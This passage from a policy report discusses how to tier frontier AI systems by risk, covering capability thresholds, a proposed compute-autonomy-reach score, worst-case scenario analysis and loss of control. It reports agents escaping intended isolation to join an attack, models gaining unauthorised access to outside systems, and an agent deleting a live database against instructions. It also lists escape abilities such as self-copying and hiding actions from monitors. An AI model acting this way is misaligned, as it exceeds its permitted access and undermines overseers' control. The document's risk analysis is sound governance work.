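Anthropic acknowledges much of this. It plans to drop the DNA screening test because a good score may not mean the designs would work. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out its threshold for AI research at the time required judgements "more subjective than we would like". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, finds that the decision depends mostly on the model's shortcomings in exercises with people. Such exercises are closer to real work than a quiz, but they are slow, and their results vary with the people involved. One chemist gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 0, while two others compared it to a knowledgeable expert.

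As a remedy, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes requiring developers to state the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the test tasks resemble the real danger. Regulators would halt development if the developers could not justify those assumptions.

A defender of capability thresholds can argue, as with the EU's compute threshold, that they only select which models need stronger protection and a fuller analysis. This argument is convincing when a model crosses a threshold, but less so when a company cites an uncrossed threshold as a reason to do less, because a dangerous model wrongly judged to be below the threshold then gets weaker protection. Anthropic's expanded safeguards reduce the harm from such a mistake in biology, but its policy allows it to change them later if it reports the change.

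## A proposed score for AI: compute, autonomy and reach

Company thresholds mostly depend on what a model can do, and leave out how many people and systems it can affect. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), Pranav Mehta of MATS Research in Berkeley proposes a score that includes both. The paper adapts the rules for global banks to AI systems that developers use inside their own laboratories. Developers often use their most capable models this way before releasing them, and most regulation applies only from release.

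Mehta calls the score "Effective Compute-at-Risk". It is a rough measure of how far harm could spread if a model acted against its developer's intentions:

score = C × A × R

- C is the "effective" training compute, in operations.
- A is autonomy, from 0 for a system that cannot act by itself to 1 for the most autonomous system in the industry. A system at 1 has unrestricted tools, runs for long periods and has wide network access.
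- R is reach, from 0 to 1, where 1 is the reach of the most widely deployed model.

The score doesn't require an estimate of how likely the model is to misbehave, so it is closer to a dam's hazard class than to expected harm. But it is measured in weighted operations rather than deaths or money, so it can rank systems but can't show how bad a failure would be.

### Three systems scored

The three systems below are invented. Two are public products, which Mehta would leave to a later phase, but the arithmetic is the same.

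| System | C | A | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in wide use by businesses | 2 × 10^26 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| Public chatbot with no tools | 2 × 10^26 | 0.02 | 1 | 4 × 10^24 |
| New frontier model in a sandbox | 10^27 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The chatbot took as much computation to train as the agent and has more users, but its score is 36 times lower. That makes sense for the risk Mehta designed the score to capture, which is a model acting on its own. The score is a poor guide to other harms. The chatbot could give the same wrong medical advice to millions of people, or help someone make a weapon, without using any tools. Mehta deals with dangerous knowledge separately, through reports to a government clearinghouse that passes them to specialists in each kind of threat.

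The third system is in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment for testing. It has five times the compute of the other two and is more autonomous than either, but its reach, R, is zero, so its score is also zero and it looks harmless. Mehta recognises that this is a problem because a developer can connect a contained model to other systems very quickly. The coordinator, the government body running the scheme, would therefore recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changed. It would also apply a "small floor", or minimum value, to R for any model above a capability threshold.

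Mehta does not specify the minimum, and the sandboxed model's score depends entirely on it:

| Minimum value of R | Score of the sandboxed model |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| 0.10 | 9 × 10^25 |

In Mehta's illustration, the top tier starts at 5 × 10^25. A minimum of 0.05 would leave the most capable of the three systems just below that tier, and a minimum of 0.06 would put it inside. Setting the minimum is a policy decision, like setting the breach width that dam engineers assume.

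### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The formula multiplies its factors, so a tenfold increase in compute raises the score as much as an increase in autonomy from 0.1 to 1. That would be right only if potential harm grew in proportion to compute, and there is little reason to think it does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk", because it is even further removed from risk than a model's capabilities are.

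The compute needed to reach a given capability is also falling. The research group Epoch AI's best guess is that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports other estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly followers can match what leaders have already done. If the fall is tenfold, a model that matches this year's leader a year later would get a tenth of the leader's score, assuming the same autonomy and reach.

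The word "effective" in Mehta's definition might solve this. Researchers often define effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which would give the two models the same C. But someone has to estimate that gain, and for one year's improvement in methods, the top of Epoch AI's range is 25 times the bottom. In Mehta's worked example, the uncertainty in autonomy and reach together is only about fourfold, and compute has no margin of error.

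Developers can also get more from a model by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass. A model that reasons at length or tries many answers might need only 10^24, which would cut its score by a factor of 100. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) had warned that this shift would weaken rules based on the scale of pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training.

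OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but was better at many useful tasks such as coding, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). New methods for the later stages of training had made it possible to cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. Epoch AI expected GPT-5 to be an exception, and compute still matters a great deal at the frontier, but a score fails at its main purpose if it ranks a better model below a worse one.

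One possible repair is to count both kinds of computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms, which it describes as imperfect:

capability ≈ a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute at the time of use)

If both weights are 0.5, a model trained with 10^26 operations that uses 10^15 on a task scores 13 + 7.5 = 20.5. A model trained with 10^25 that uses 10^16 scores 12.5 + 8, which is also 20.5. But the computation used on a task varies by task, even for the same model, and a user with more money can increase it. A regulator would probably have to use the most computation that the developer allows for any task.

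Even the training figure is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether it should include failed training runs, or the compute another model used to produce training data. A developer could leave out whatever the rules did not clearly cover. It could also adapt an existing model and count only the compute it added, which is typically less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

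Outsiders can check the figure only roughly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. But Epoch AI's counts of individual models above a given amount of compute include only publicly announced ones. The coordinator would need the developer's records to score internal systems, as Mehta wants.

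Compute still helps separate a few very large models from thousands of small ones, which is why Ansari accepts it as a first screen. It is much less reliable for ranking the large models against each other, as the score requires. Mehta does not rely entirely on compute, because a dangerous result on a capability test could lead to tighter controls at once, whatever the score.

### Judging autonomy

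No instrument measures autonomy, so an assessor would have to look at a system's tools, permissions, memory and usual task length, and then choose a number. Mehta demonstrates this with "Model X", a hypothetical research agent with a C of 3 × 10^26. It has broad access to tools and can work for long periods, but it cannot deploy code by itself, so its autonomy is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but its reach is 0.15 rather than almost zero because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's production systems.

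The company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the assessor gives a range for each factor: 0.55 to 0.85 for autonomy and 0.10 to 0.25 for reach. Mehta uses the top of each range to set the tier:

- Best estimate: 3 × 10^26 × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10^25
- Top of the ranges: 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

Model X falls in the top tier under the second figure but not under the first. A company that wanted the lower tier would have a reason to tell the assessor more. Wales takes a similar approach to reservoirs, provisionally designating doubtful cases as high-risk.

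A developer could still manipulate the result. It could split an agent into a program that plans and one that carries out the plans, and have each scored as less autonomous than the whole. It could also connect the most powerful tools after the assessment and be slow to report the change. Mehta expects manipulation because banks have long chosen favourable assumptions when they calculate their own risk-weighted assets. The Basel rules now limit the benefit by not letting a bank's own calculation bring the total below 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method.

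Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring AI systems, which any trained assessor would apply in the same way. Developers would publish the standard score next to their own, and outside auditors could check both. The tables do not exist yet, and whoever writes them will have to deal with an overlap between autonomy and reach. Mehta's description of full autonomy includes wide network access, which also increases reach. If cutting off the network halved both factors, the score would fall to a quarter of its original value. A mistake about network access would also distort the score through both factors.

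### Measuring reach, and getting it wrong

A developer can count a model's users and list the systems it has connected to the model. It is harder to trace what those systems affect, especially when other companies build products on the model. Incident reports from those companies and their customers would help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports such reporting, but notes evidence of low compliance in other fields, even where reporting is mandatory.

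Reach can be hard to measure even for a model in a sandbox, where the developer intends it to have none. In July 2026, OpenAI tested a large number of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had managed to communicate, and that about 700 took part in an attack on an outside company. An assessor relying on the test's design would probably have scored those agents' reach close to zero.

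In September, Anthropic assessed four earlier incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, but it missed a group of tests that had also been online. In August, the company found the fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

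The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access. An accurate assessment would have included that access. In the four cases Anthropic assessed, by contrast, the assessor would have repeated the developer's mistake.

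These searches suggest that serious incidents are rare compared with the number of tests, but they do not show how often a sandbox is open without anything going wrong. The problem also extends beyond two companies. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that in October, agents in an outside firm's test tried to exploit Epoch AI's website but reached no private data.

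Suppose the sandboxed model in the earlier example has a minimum reach of 0.05, but a configuration error gives it a true reach of 0.5. Its score should be 4.5 × 10^26, about three times that of the widely used agent, instead of 4.5 × 10^25. Mehta's safeguards would not catch the error. The ranges widen when a company withholds information, but this company would have disclosed everything it believed. The coordinator recalculates the score when reach changes, but nobody would know that it had changed.

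A stricter rule would treat the sandbox as a safeguard and ignore it, as the Department of Energy ignores sprinklers. The assessor would assume that the sandbox had failed and estimate what the model could then affect. This would measure consequence better, but nearly every capable model might get a similar value for reach, and developers would lose an incentive to keep their models contained. The regulator could preserve that incentive by ignoring the sandbox when it assigns the tier but counting it, after an inspection, when it decides which further controls the model needs.

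### A scale that moves with the leader

Autonomy and reach are both measured relative to the leading system, so a system's score can change even if the system does not. Bank scores have the same weakness. If a rival released an agent that assessors considered twice as autonomous as today's leader, the widely used agent's autonomy would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and its score would halve, although it could do as much harm as before. If every system became twice as autonomous, none of the autonomy values would change.

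This flaw is serious because the industry is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If every developer ran 4.6 times as many agents and connected them to 4.6 times as many systems, every value of R would stay the same.

Compute has no such ceiling, so scores rise as it grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. A successor to Model X with five times the compute and the same autonomy and reach would have a best-estimate score of about 1.6 × 10^26, three times the boundary of the top tier. If the boundary stayed fixed, most frontier systems would soon be in that tier, but if the regulator raised it in line with compute, the scores would no longer reflect growth in the industry.

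Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it makes the threshold harder for developers to plan around. Mehta also adds a "Capability Surge Index" to track the whole industry. It combines growth in the leading developers' total score with results from dangerous-capability tests and progress on standard tasks for agents. Regulators would tighten requirements when progress sped up and could relax them when it slowed.

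The test results could reveal growth that the total score misses. But the index tracks the speed of progress rather than the level reached, so requirements might loosen even when models are more dangerous than ever. Mehta defends this on political grounds, arguing that rules that visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive a change of government. A simpler way to fix the scale would be to give the leading system of a particular year a score of 1 and let later systems score above it.

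### Which duties follow the system and which the developer

The score places a system in a tier, and two other measures help determine what the developer must do next. The first is the number of hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with less weight for testers who are not independent or have limited access. Model X's testers logged 1,680 hours, which the weighting reduces to 588, below the illustrative minimum of 1,000. The second is how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Model X scores 0.62 and needs 0.75. This measure is closer to a probability of failure, so the proposal keeps consequence and likelihood partly separate, much as dam agencies do.

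The company would have to restrict Model X's network access, stop it from writing to the pipeline until an independent audit, and add no users or tools for the time being. It would also have to arrange an independent evaluation before anyone reconsidered the tier.

Mehta would also designate some developers as "Systemically Important AI Institutions", based on the global list of systemically important banks. These would be laboratories whose failure would endanger the wider AI industry because of their capabilities, share of computing power or links to other systems. Mehta gives no formula or cutoff for the designation.

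| Basis | What it determines |
|---|---|
| The system's score | Its tier, and the minimum testing and robustness required |
| The system's test results | Whether it needs further isolation, limits on tools or users, or an audit |
| The developer's designation | Stricter requirements in proportion to the laboratory's overall footprint, whatever any single model scores |
| The pace of progress across the industry | Whether requirements tighten or relax |

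Designation matters most where a score is missing or wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties, if they emerge, will probably do so during training, when they are hardest to detect. A developer's duties can also cover dangers not tied to any one model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest deciding which developers are covered by their annual spending on AI research or computing, which an accountant could check. Mehta's criteria track potential harm more closely but leave far more to the regulator's judgement.

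That judgement can change with the government. In March 2026, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed new guidance on designating large financial companies that are not banks. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026), the guidance would make Federal Reserve supervision of these companies "all but impossible". Mehta cites the proposal as a warning, and would let developers challenge a designation in court. The AI scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the two US agencies Mehta has in mind can currently require reports of AI incidents. Until a law changed that, a developer could leave the scheme if it disliked its score.

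## Scenario analysis: working out the worst case for a general-purpose system

Assessors use scenario analysis to try to estimate the deaths and costs that a score based on compute, autonomy and reach leaves out. They assume that the system has failed in a particular way, follow the effects from one organisation to the next, and add up the harm, much as a dam engineer assumes a breach and traces where the water goes. Unlike a dam, which does harm mainly by releasing what it holds, a general-purpose model can do harm in several unrelated ways, so assessors have to analyse each one and then decide which result to use.

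### What counts as a failure

At least five kinds of event belong in the analysis:

- Misuse: someone uses the model to do harm, for example to break into a company's network.
- Harmful autonomous action: an AI agent damages something that nobody asked it to touch.
- Theft: someone copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and runs the copy without the developer's controls.
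- Shared error: the same mistake reaches many users because they all rely on one model.
- Outage: the model stops working, and so do the services that depend on it.

A misused model works as its developer built it, so "failure" here has to include more than malfunction. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) asks assessors to consider both competence (dangerous things a system does well) and incompetence (useful things it does badly). It suggests that competence could do the greater harm in highly capable systems.

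The harm from an autonomous action depends mostly on what the agent can reach. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, gives an example from July 2025, when an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. That mistake hurt one company, but the same kind of mistake by an agent with similar access to a payment network could do far more damage.

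Theft of the model does little direct harm to the public, but the developer can't monitor, update or withdraw a stolen copy. An assessor should therefore treat theft as the start of a misuse scenario in which none of the developer's controls work.

Shared errors are the easiest to underestimate. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) warned in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that a general-purpose model could fail in several high-stakes fields at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance a year of a software error that kills two patients. If every hospital has its own software, there will be about ten separate errors and 20 deaths a year. If they all use the same model and fail together, there will be no deaths in 99 years out of 100 and 2,000 deaths in the other year. Expected harm is 20 deaths a year in both cases, but a single failure of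 the shared model kills 1,000 times as many people.

The World Internet Conference cites a finding by the Financial Stability Board that a small number of companies supply most of the chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. If many banks rely on the same supplier for core work, an outage there could affect all of them.

### Carrying over the dam rules

A dam engineer has to assume a realistic breach, then judge whether it would probably kill people. Someone assessing an AI model would assume that a person tries to misuse it, or that it acts harmfully, and judge what would probably follow. The result depends heavily on the attacker. A government laboratory that could do the same harm unaided gains nothing from the model, while someone with no relevant skill may not get far even with its help. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier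 Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, chose an attacker between these extremes, with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model.

The assessor could leave out a scenario that needs several unrelated coincidences or an ability that the model lacks. The second reason is riskier, because a model that fails a test for an ability may still have it.

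A dam gets the highest class that any realistic case produces. Wisakanto and colleagues also take the highest result, so that averaging cannot hide the worst scenario. This matters even more for a general-purpose model, which may have many harmless uses and one that could do terrible harm. If the results were averaged, the developer could lower the result by adding more harmless uses. But when the worst scenario sets the result, a more imaginative assessor will reach a higher one, so a regulator would need a common list of scenarios that every assessor has to work through.

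FEMA does not let engineers count evacuation plans when they classify a dam by hazard. An AI assessment would likewise ignore refusals, monitoring, identity checks, sandboxes and security against theft. This is realistic for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals. The assessor would still count the hospitals connected to a model, because that number affects how much harm a failure could do, as the amount of plutonium in a building does. The assessor could use the largest number that the developer may connect before a new assessment. A developer could then lower its tier by connecting fewer hospitals, but not by promising closer monitoring.

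An upstream dam must have at least as high a class as any dam its failure could help bring down. By the same rule, a model that can change a power company's software, or the training of a more capable successor, would be classed at least as high as that system. An assessor can stop tracing the harm once a scenario reaches the top class. Before that point, it is hard to know where to stop, because harm that passes from a software supplier to its customers, and from them to their customers, does not necessarily shrink along the way as a flood does.

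The remaining rule is to count only incremental harm. For a dam, this means subtracting the damage the storm would have caused even if the dam had held. For a model, the assessor would subtract the harm people could do with search engines, textbooks and hired experts. It is much less clear whether to subtract the harm they could do with other AI models.

### The trap in comparing a model with its rivals

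Suppose that one type of cyberattack costs the world $10 billion a year without AI. The cost rises to $30 billion if criminals have one capable model, and to $32 billion if they have five similar ones. Suppose also that withdrawing any one of the five would save only $0.5 billion, because the criminals would switch to another. Each developer can truthfully report that its model adds $0.5 billion. The five reports add up to $2.5 billion, but the models together add $22 billion, so $19.5 billion does not appear in any developer's assessment.

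Comparing each model with its predecessors has a similar effect. If every new open-weight model raises the worst-case harm by 10 percent over the best existing one, no single release looks important. But after ten releases, the worst-case harm is about 2.6 times what it was (1.1^10).

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, an open-weight model it was preparing to release, is a careful example of an incremental comparison. Wallace and colleagues trained a version that would not refuse harmful requests, made it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity, and compared it with other models. This version performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both fields, but slightly better than other open-weight models on some biology tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, another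 open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The study follows the rule against counting safeguards better than most, because it tested what a determined attacker could do with the model. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, and they acknowledge that this made them underestimate the rivals' worst case. So gpt-oss probably added even less than the comparison suggested. But it also raised the baseline slightly for the next developer, who could compare a new model with gpt-oss and conclude that the new model also adds little.

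*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a coordination problem, because one company's precautions achieve less if others do not take them. Its model of cyber harm uses a world without AI assistance as the baseline. A regulator could assign tiers using that baseline, or one set at a fixed date, and consider rival models only when deciding what a particular developer must do. It could also assess similar models as a group and give each one the group's class. The drawback of either approach is that an unremarkable model released after its rivals would face close oversight even if keeping it off the market would protect nobody. That is easier to justify if the tier requires outside testing than if it prevents release.

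### Scales for the size of the harm

Once a scenario has a loss estimate, the assessor needs a scale to turn it into a class. Wisakanto and colleagues provide one with six levels, paired with a separate likelihood scale that a consequence tier would not use.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
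| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | The attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $400 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The published table lists $40 billion at level 4. This is probably a misprint, since the levels on either side equate one death with $10 million.

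Each level starts at a death toll at least 20 times that of the level below, so a tenfold error in an estimate can move a scenario by at most one level. The levels are also coarse, since level 3 covers both 700 deaths and 39,000. The word "catastrophic" is used for very different levels of harm. California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk starts at roughly level 2, while Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths as an example, which is around level 5.

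The World Internet Conference rates potential consequences without figures, by how far the harm could spread, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. It rates urgency separately, by the harm already occurring, how fast it is spreading and how much time there is to intervene. Where both are high, it recommends testing for dangerous abilities before release and keeping a way to shut the system down. Including reversibility is useful because a three-day outage and a stolen model might cost the same in the first week, but the outage ends and nobody can recall the stolen copy. However, two assessors could easily disagree about whether harm is "widespread", and a company would have good grounds to contest a legal duty that depended on the answer.

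### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading AI models that had no safety classifiers switched on. Over eight weeks, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

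| Result | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

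The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make laboratory work easy for beginners, but weaker evidence that they did not help at all. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial measured what typical novices did with models now more than a year old, whereas a worst-case assessor would want to know what the most capable attacker could do with the latest model.

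A more basic limit is that the trial measured people's chance of success. That helps estimate the probability of an attack, but not the number of deaths, which would depend on the disease and on how well governments responded. If a model could realistically enable somebody to start a pandemic, the scenario would be around level 5 whether the model raised the chance of success by 40 percent or by 160 percent. The consequence tier therefore depends mainly on whether a model could enable some realistic attacker to succeed who would otherwise fail, and much less on the size of the average improvement. Anterola and colleagues tried to calculate expected harm for biological misuse as well as for cyberattacks, and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

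### Estimates of cyber harm

There is more data on cybercrime, because it happens every day. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack. Each multiplies four factors:

yearly harm = (attackers) × (attempts per attacker) × (chance of success) × (damage per success)

The researchers first estimated the factors without AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had a model that could solve security problems of a given difficulty. Nine human experts did this for one kind of attack, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight kinds, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine cases, the best AI of the time increased the expected harm. No single factor explained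 the increase across the cases.

The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. The simulated experts estimated quantities up to 70 percent lower than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They published the numbers so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, which is probably the best use of them at present.

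Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so a threshold based on reported losses would start far too low. As evidence of what models can do, they use a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, were the first models to complete it. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 in an early evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one.

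To see how the method of release changes the harm, they multiply the result by an exposure factor, with access for the general public set at 1. Restricted access is below 1, and open weights can be above it. They calculate that a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies that public access would add roughly:

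$1 billion ÷ 0.015 ≈ $67 billion a year

The result rises and falls with the starting estimate of the cost of cybercrime. If that cost is only $100 billion a year, public access adds about $13 billion, still above $1 billion. The estimates for restricted access are much less certain. Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors and most other inputs themselves, as illustrations.

These calculations estimate expected harm, so an assessor cannot copy the result directly into a consequence scale. The $67 billion is a yearly total over a very large number of attacks, each of which might cause only modest damage. In the main calculation, AI increases the number of attacks and their success rate, while the damage from each successful attack stays the same. Under the single-incident rule in the American state laws, a model could therefore add $67 billion a year in cybercrime without crossing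 a $1 billion threshold. To count such harm, a regulator would have to treat the model's release as the event and add up the harm that followed within, say, a year.

### What insurers' estimates can add

Insurers of factories already estimate worst cases. Their terms vary, but many distinguish a "probable maximum loss", the loss if some protection fails, from a "maximum foreseeable loss", the loss if the sprinklers and alarms all fail and the fire burns until it runs out of fuel or reaches a solid barrier. The maximum foreseeable loss is close to the unmitigated consequence, at least for property. Insurers also track accumulation, the number of their customers a single event could affect. An insurer that asked every hospital it covers which AI model it uses could learn how many of them rely on the same one, which the hospitals and the developer may not know.

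Insurers' claims records could replace some of the guesswork about outages and ordinary errors, but they are much less useful for the largest losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout proposes that governments require the major AI developers to insure against these risks, ideally through a specialised insurer they own jointly. He thinks such an insurer is unlikely to appear without this requirement.

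An insurer's maximum loss also depends on the contract. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an attack causes $20 billion in damage, the insurer loses at most $500 million. Because this figure depends more on the policy than on the model, a regulator should ask for the estimate of total damage before any policy limit is applied. An insurer that expected never to pay for damage above the limit would have little reason to estimate that damage carefully.

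To set a premium, insurers also need some idea of how often losses occur. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a standard insurance model in which both the number of harmful events in a year and the size of each are random. Insurers can estimate both from past claims for fires, but advanced AI has little history to draw on, so the paper proposes combining such a model with written scenarios of what a disaster might look like.

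### One model, three scenarios

Rowan is an invented general-purpose model. Up to 1,200 hospitals may use it to calculate drug doses, and 60,000 businesses rely on it for daily work. Its developer's tests suggest that it cannot give meaningful help with biological weapons. A regulator uses the severity levels of Wisakanto and colleagues to sort systems into three tiers: basic for level 1, middle for level 2 and top for level 3 or above. The assessor uses the top of each range and measures incremental harm against a world without AI.

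In the shared-error scenario, an update makes Rowan recommend too much of a common drug to patients with weak kidneys. Each hospital treats five such patients a day, or 6,000 a day across all hospitals. The assessor assumes that no pharmacist catches the mistake and that it continues until doctors notice the pattern of deaths, after two to seven days. The mistake kills between 0.2 and 1 percent of these patients.

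In the theft scenario, criminals steal a copy of Rowan, break into a software supplier and use the supplier's next update to shut down its customers. Between 10,000 and 15,000 firms lose $1 million to $2 million each. The assessor subtracts the $1 billion in damage that the same criminals could have done without AI.

In the outage scenario, Rowan is unavailable for one to three days, and each business loses between $5,000 and $20,000 a day.

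| Scenario | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 6,000 × 2 × 0.002 = 24 deaths | 6,000 × 7 × 0.01 = 420 deaths | 2 |
| Theft | 10,000 × $1 million − $1 billion = $9 billion | 15,000 × $2 million − $1 billion = $29 billion | 3 |
| Outage | 60,000 × $5,000 × 1 = $0.3 billion | 60,000 × $20,000 × 3 = $3.6 billion | 2 |

Rowan is in the top tier because of the theft scenario alone. If the attack also brought down the data centres that run Rowan, the rule on chains would add the cost of the outage, for a total of $32.6 billion, which is still level 3.

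The assessor can then change one assumption at a time:

| Change | Effect | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses from the theft are a third of the estimate | $9 billion at most, still level 3 | Top |
| The developer may connect 2,000 hospitals | The shared error could kill 700, also level 3 | Top |
| Tests missed an ability to help start a pandemic | A new scenario at about level 5 | Top |
| The assessor trusts the developer's security and leaves out theft | The other two scenarios are level 2 | Middle |
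| The assessor compares Rowan with a rival model that could do $9.5 billion to $28 billion of the same damage | Rowan adds only $0.5 billion to $2 billion, level 2 | Middle |

The tier stays the same even if the estimate of theft losses is off by a factor of three, which is reassuring because nobody could estimate them more precisely. However, a change in the rules on safeguards or on incremental harm would change the tier. Both rules are policy choices that a regulator would have to make in advance for every developer. If each developer could choose, Rowan's developer would have an obvious reason to prefer the comparison with its rival.

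If the developer reduced the number of hospitals, the tier would not change, because the theft scenario would remain. This is a drawback of taking the maximum. A regulator could still reward the reduction when deciding which controls Rowan needs.

### Loss of control

The Rowan example leaves out the possibility that a model escapes human control and keeps acting against people's interests. A dam engineer can calculate an upper limit on a flood because the reservoir holds a known amount of water. There would be no such limit on the harm from an AI system that could copy itself, earn or steal money and resist attempts to stop it, because the damage would depend on what it did next and how people responded. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar comparison with a rocket, whose failure can be disastrous but stays within understood limits. They think advanced AI could change the conditions in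 which it operates, "potentially leading to unbounded harms".

Researchers disagree about the likely outcome as well as the probability. Some expect that people would contain an escaped model after limited damage, while others think a sufficiently capable one could kill everyone. The World Internet Conference accepts that the consequences could be existential, but thinks the conditions that would trigger them are not well enough understood. Chin treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Gradual loss is especially hard to fit into a scenario because there may be no moment of failure at which to start it.

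The rule that a costlier failure must be rarer is of little practical help here. If a regulator took the limit of 0.001 expected deaths a year from the sloping part of the Bureau of Reclamation's chart and applied it to the whole human population, the highest acceptable chance would be:

0.001 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1 in 8 trillion a year

No test could show that a model meets such a standard. The calculation would amount to a ban on any model that could realistically escape control, which a regulator could impose without doing the calculation.

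Tiers can still be useful because the top one, like the high hazard class for dams, needs no upper limit. If one assessor put the worst outcome of an escape at one million deaths and another put it at one billion, both would place the model in Rowan's top tier. The regulator could then require outside testing before the developer uses the model internally, limits on the model's access to its own training, and a tested shutdown procedure.

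The assessors would still have to agree that the model could realistically escape. They could look for specific abilities, such as copying itself to outside computers, paying for its own computing and hiding its actions from monitors. Assuming that every model had these abilities would put every model in the top tier, which would then be useless for deciding where to send inspectors. But if assessors required proof, they might not get it until a model had escaped.

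## Should frontier AI be tiered by consequence alone?

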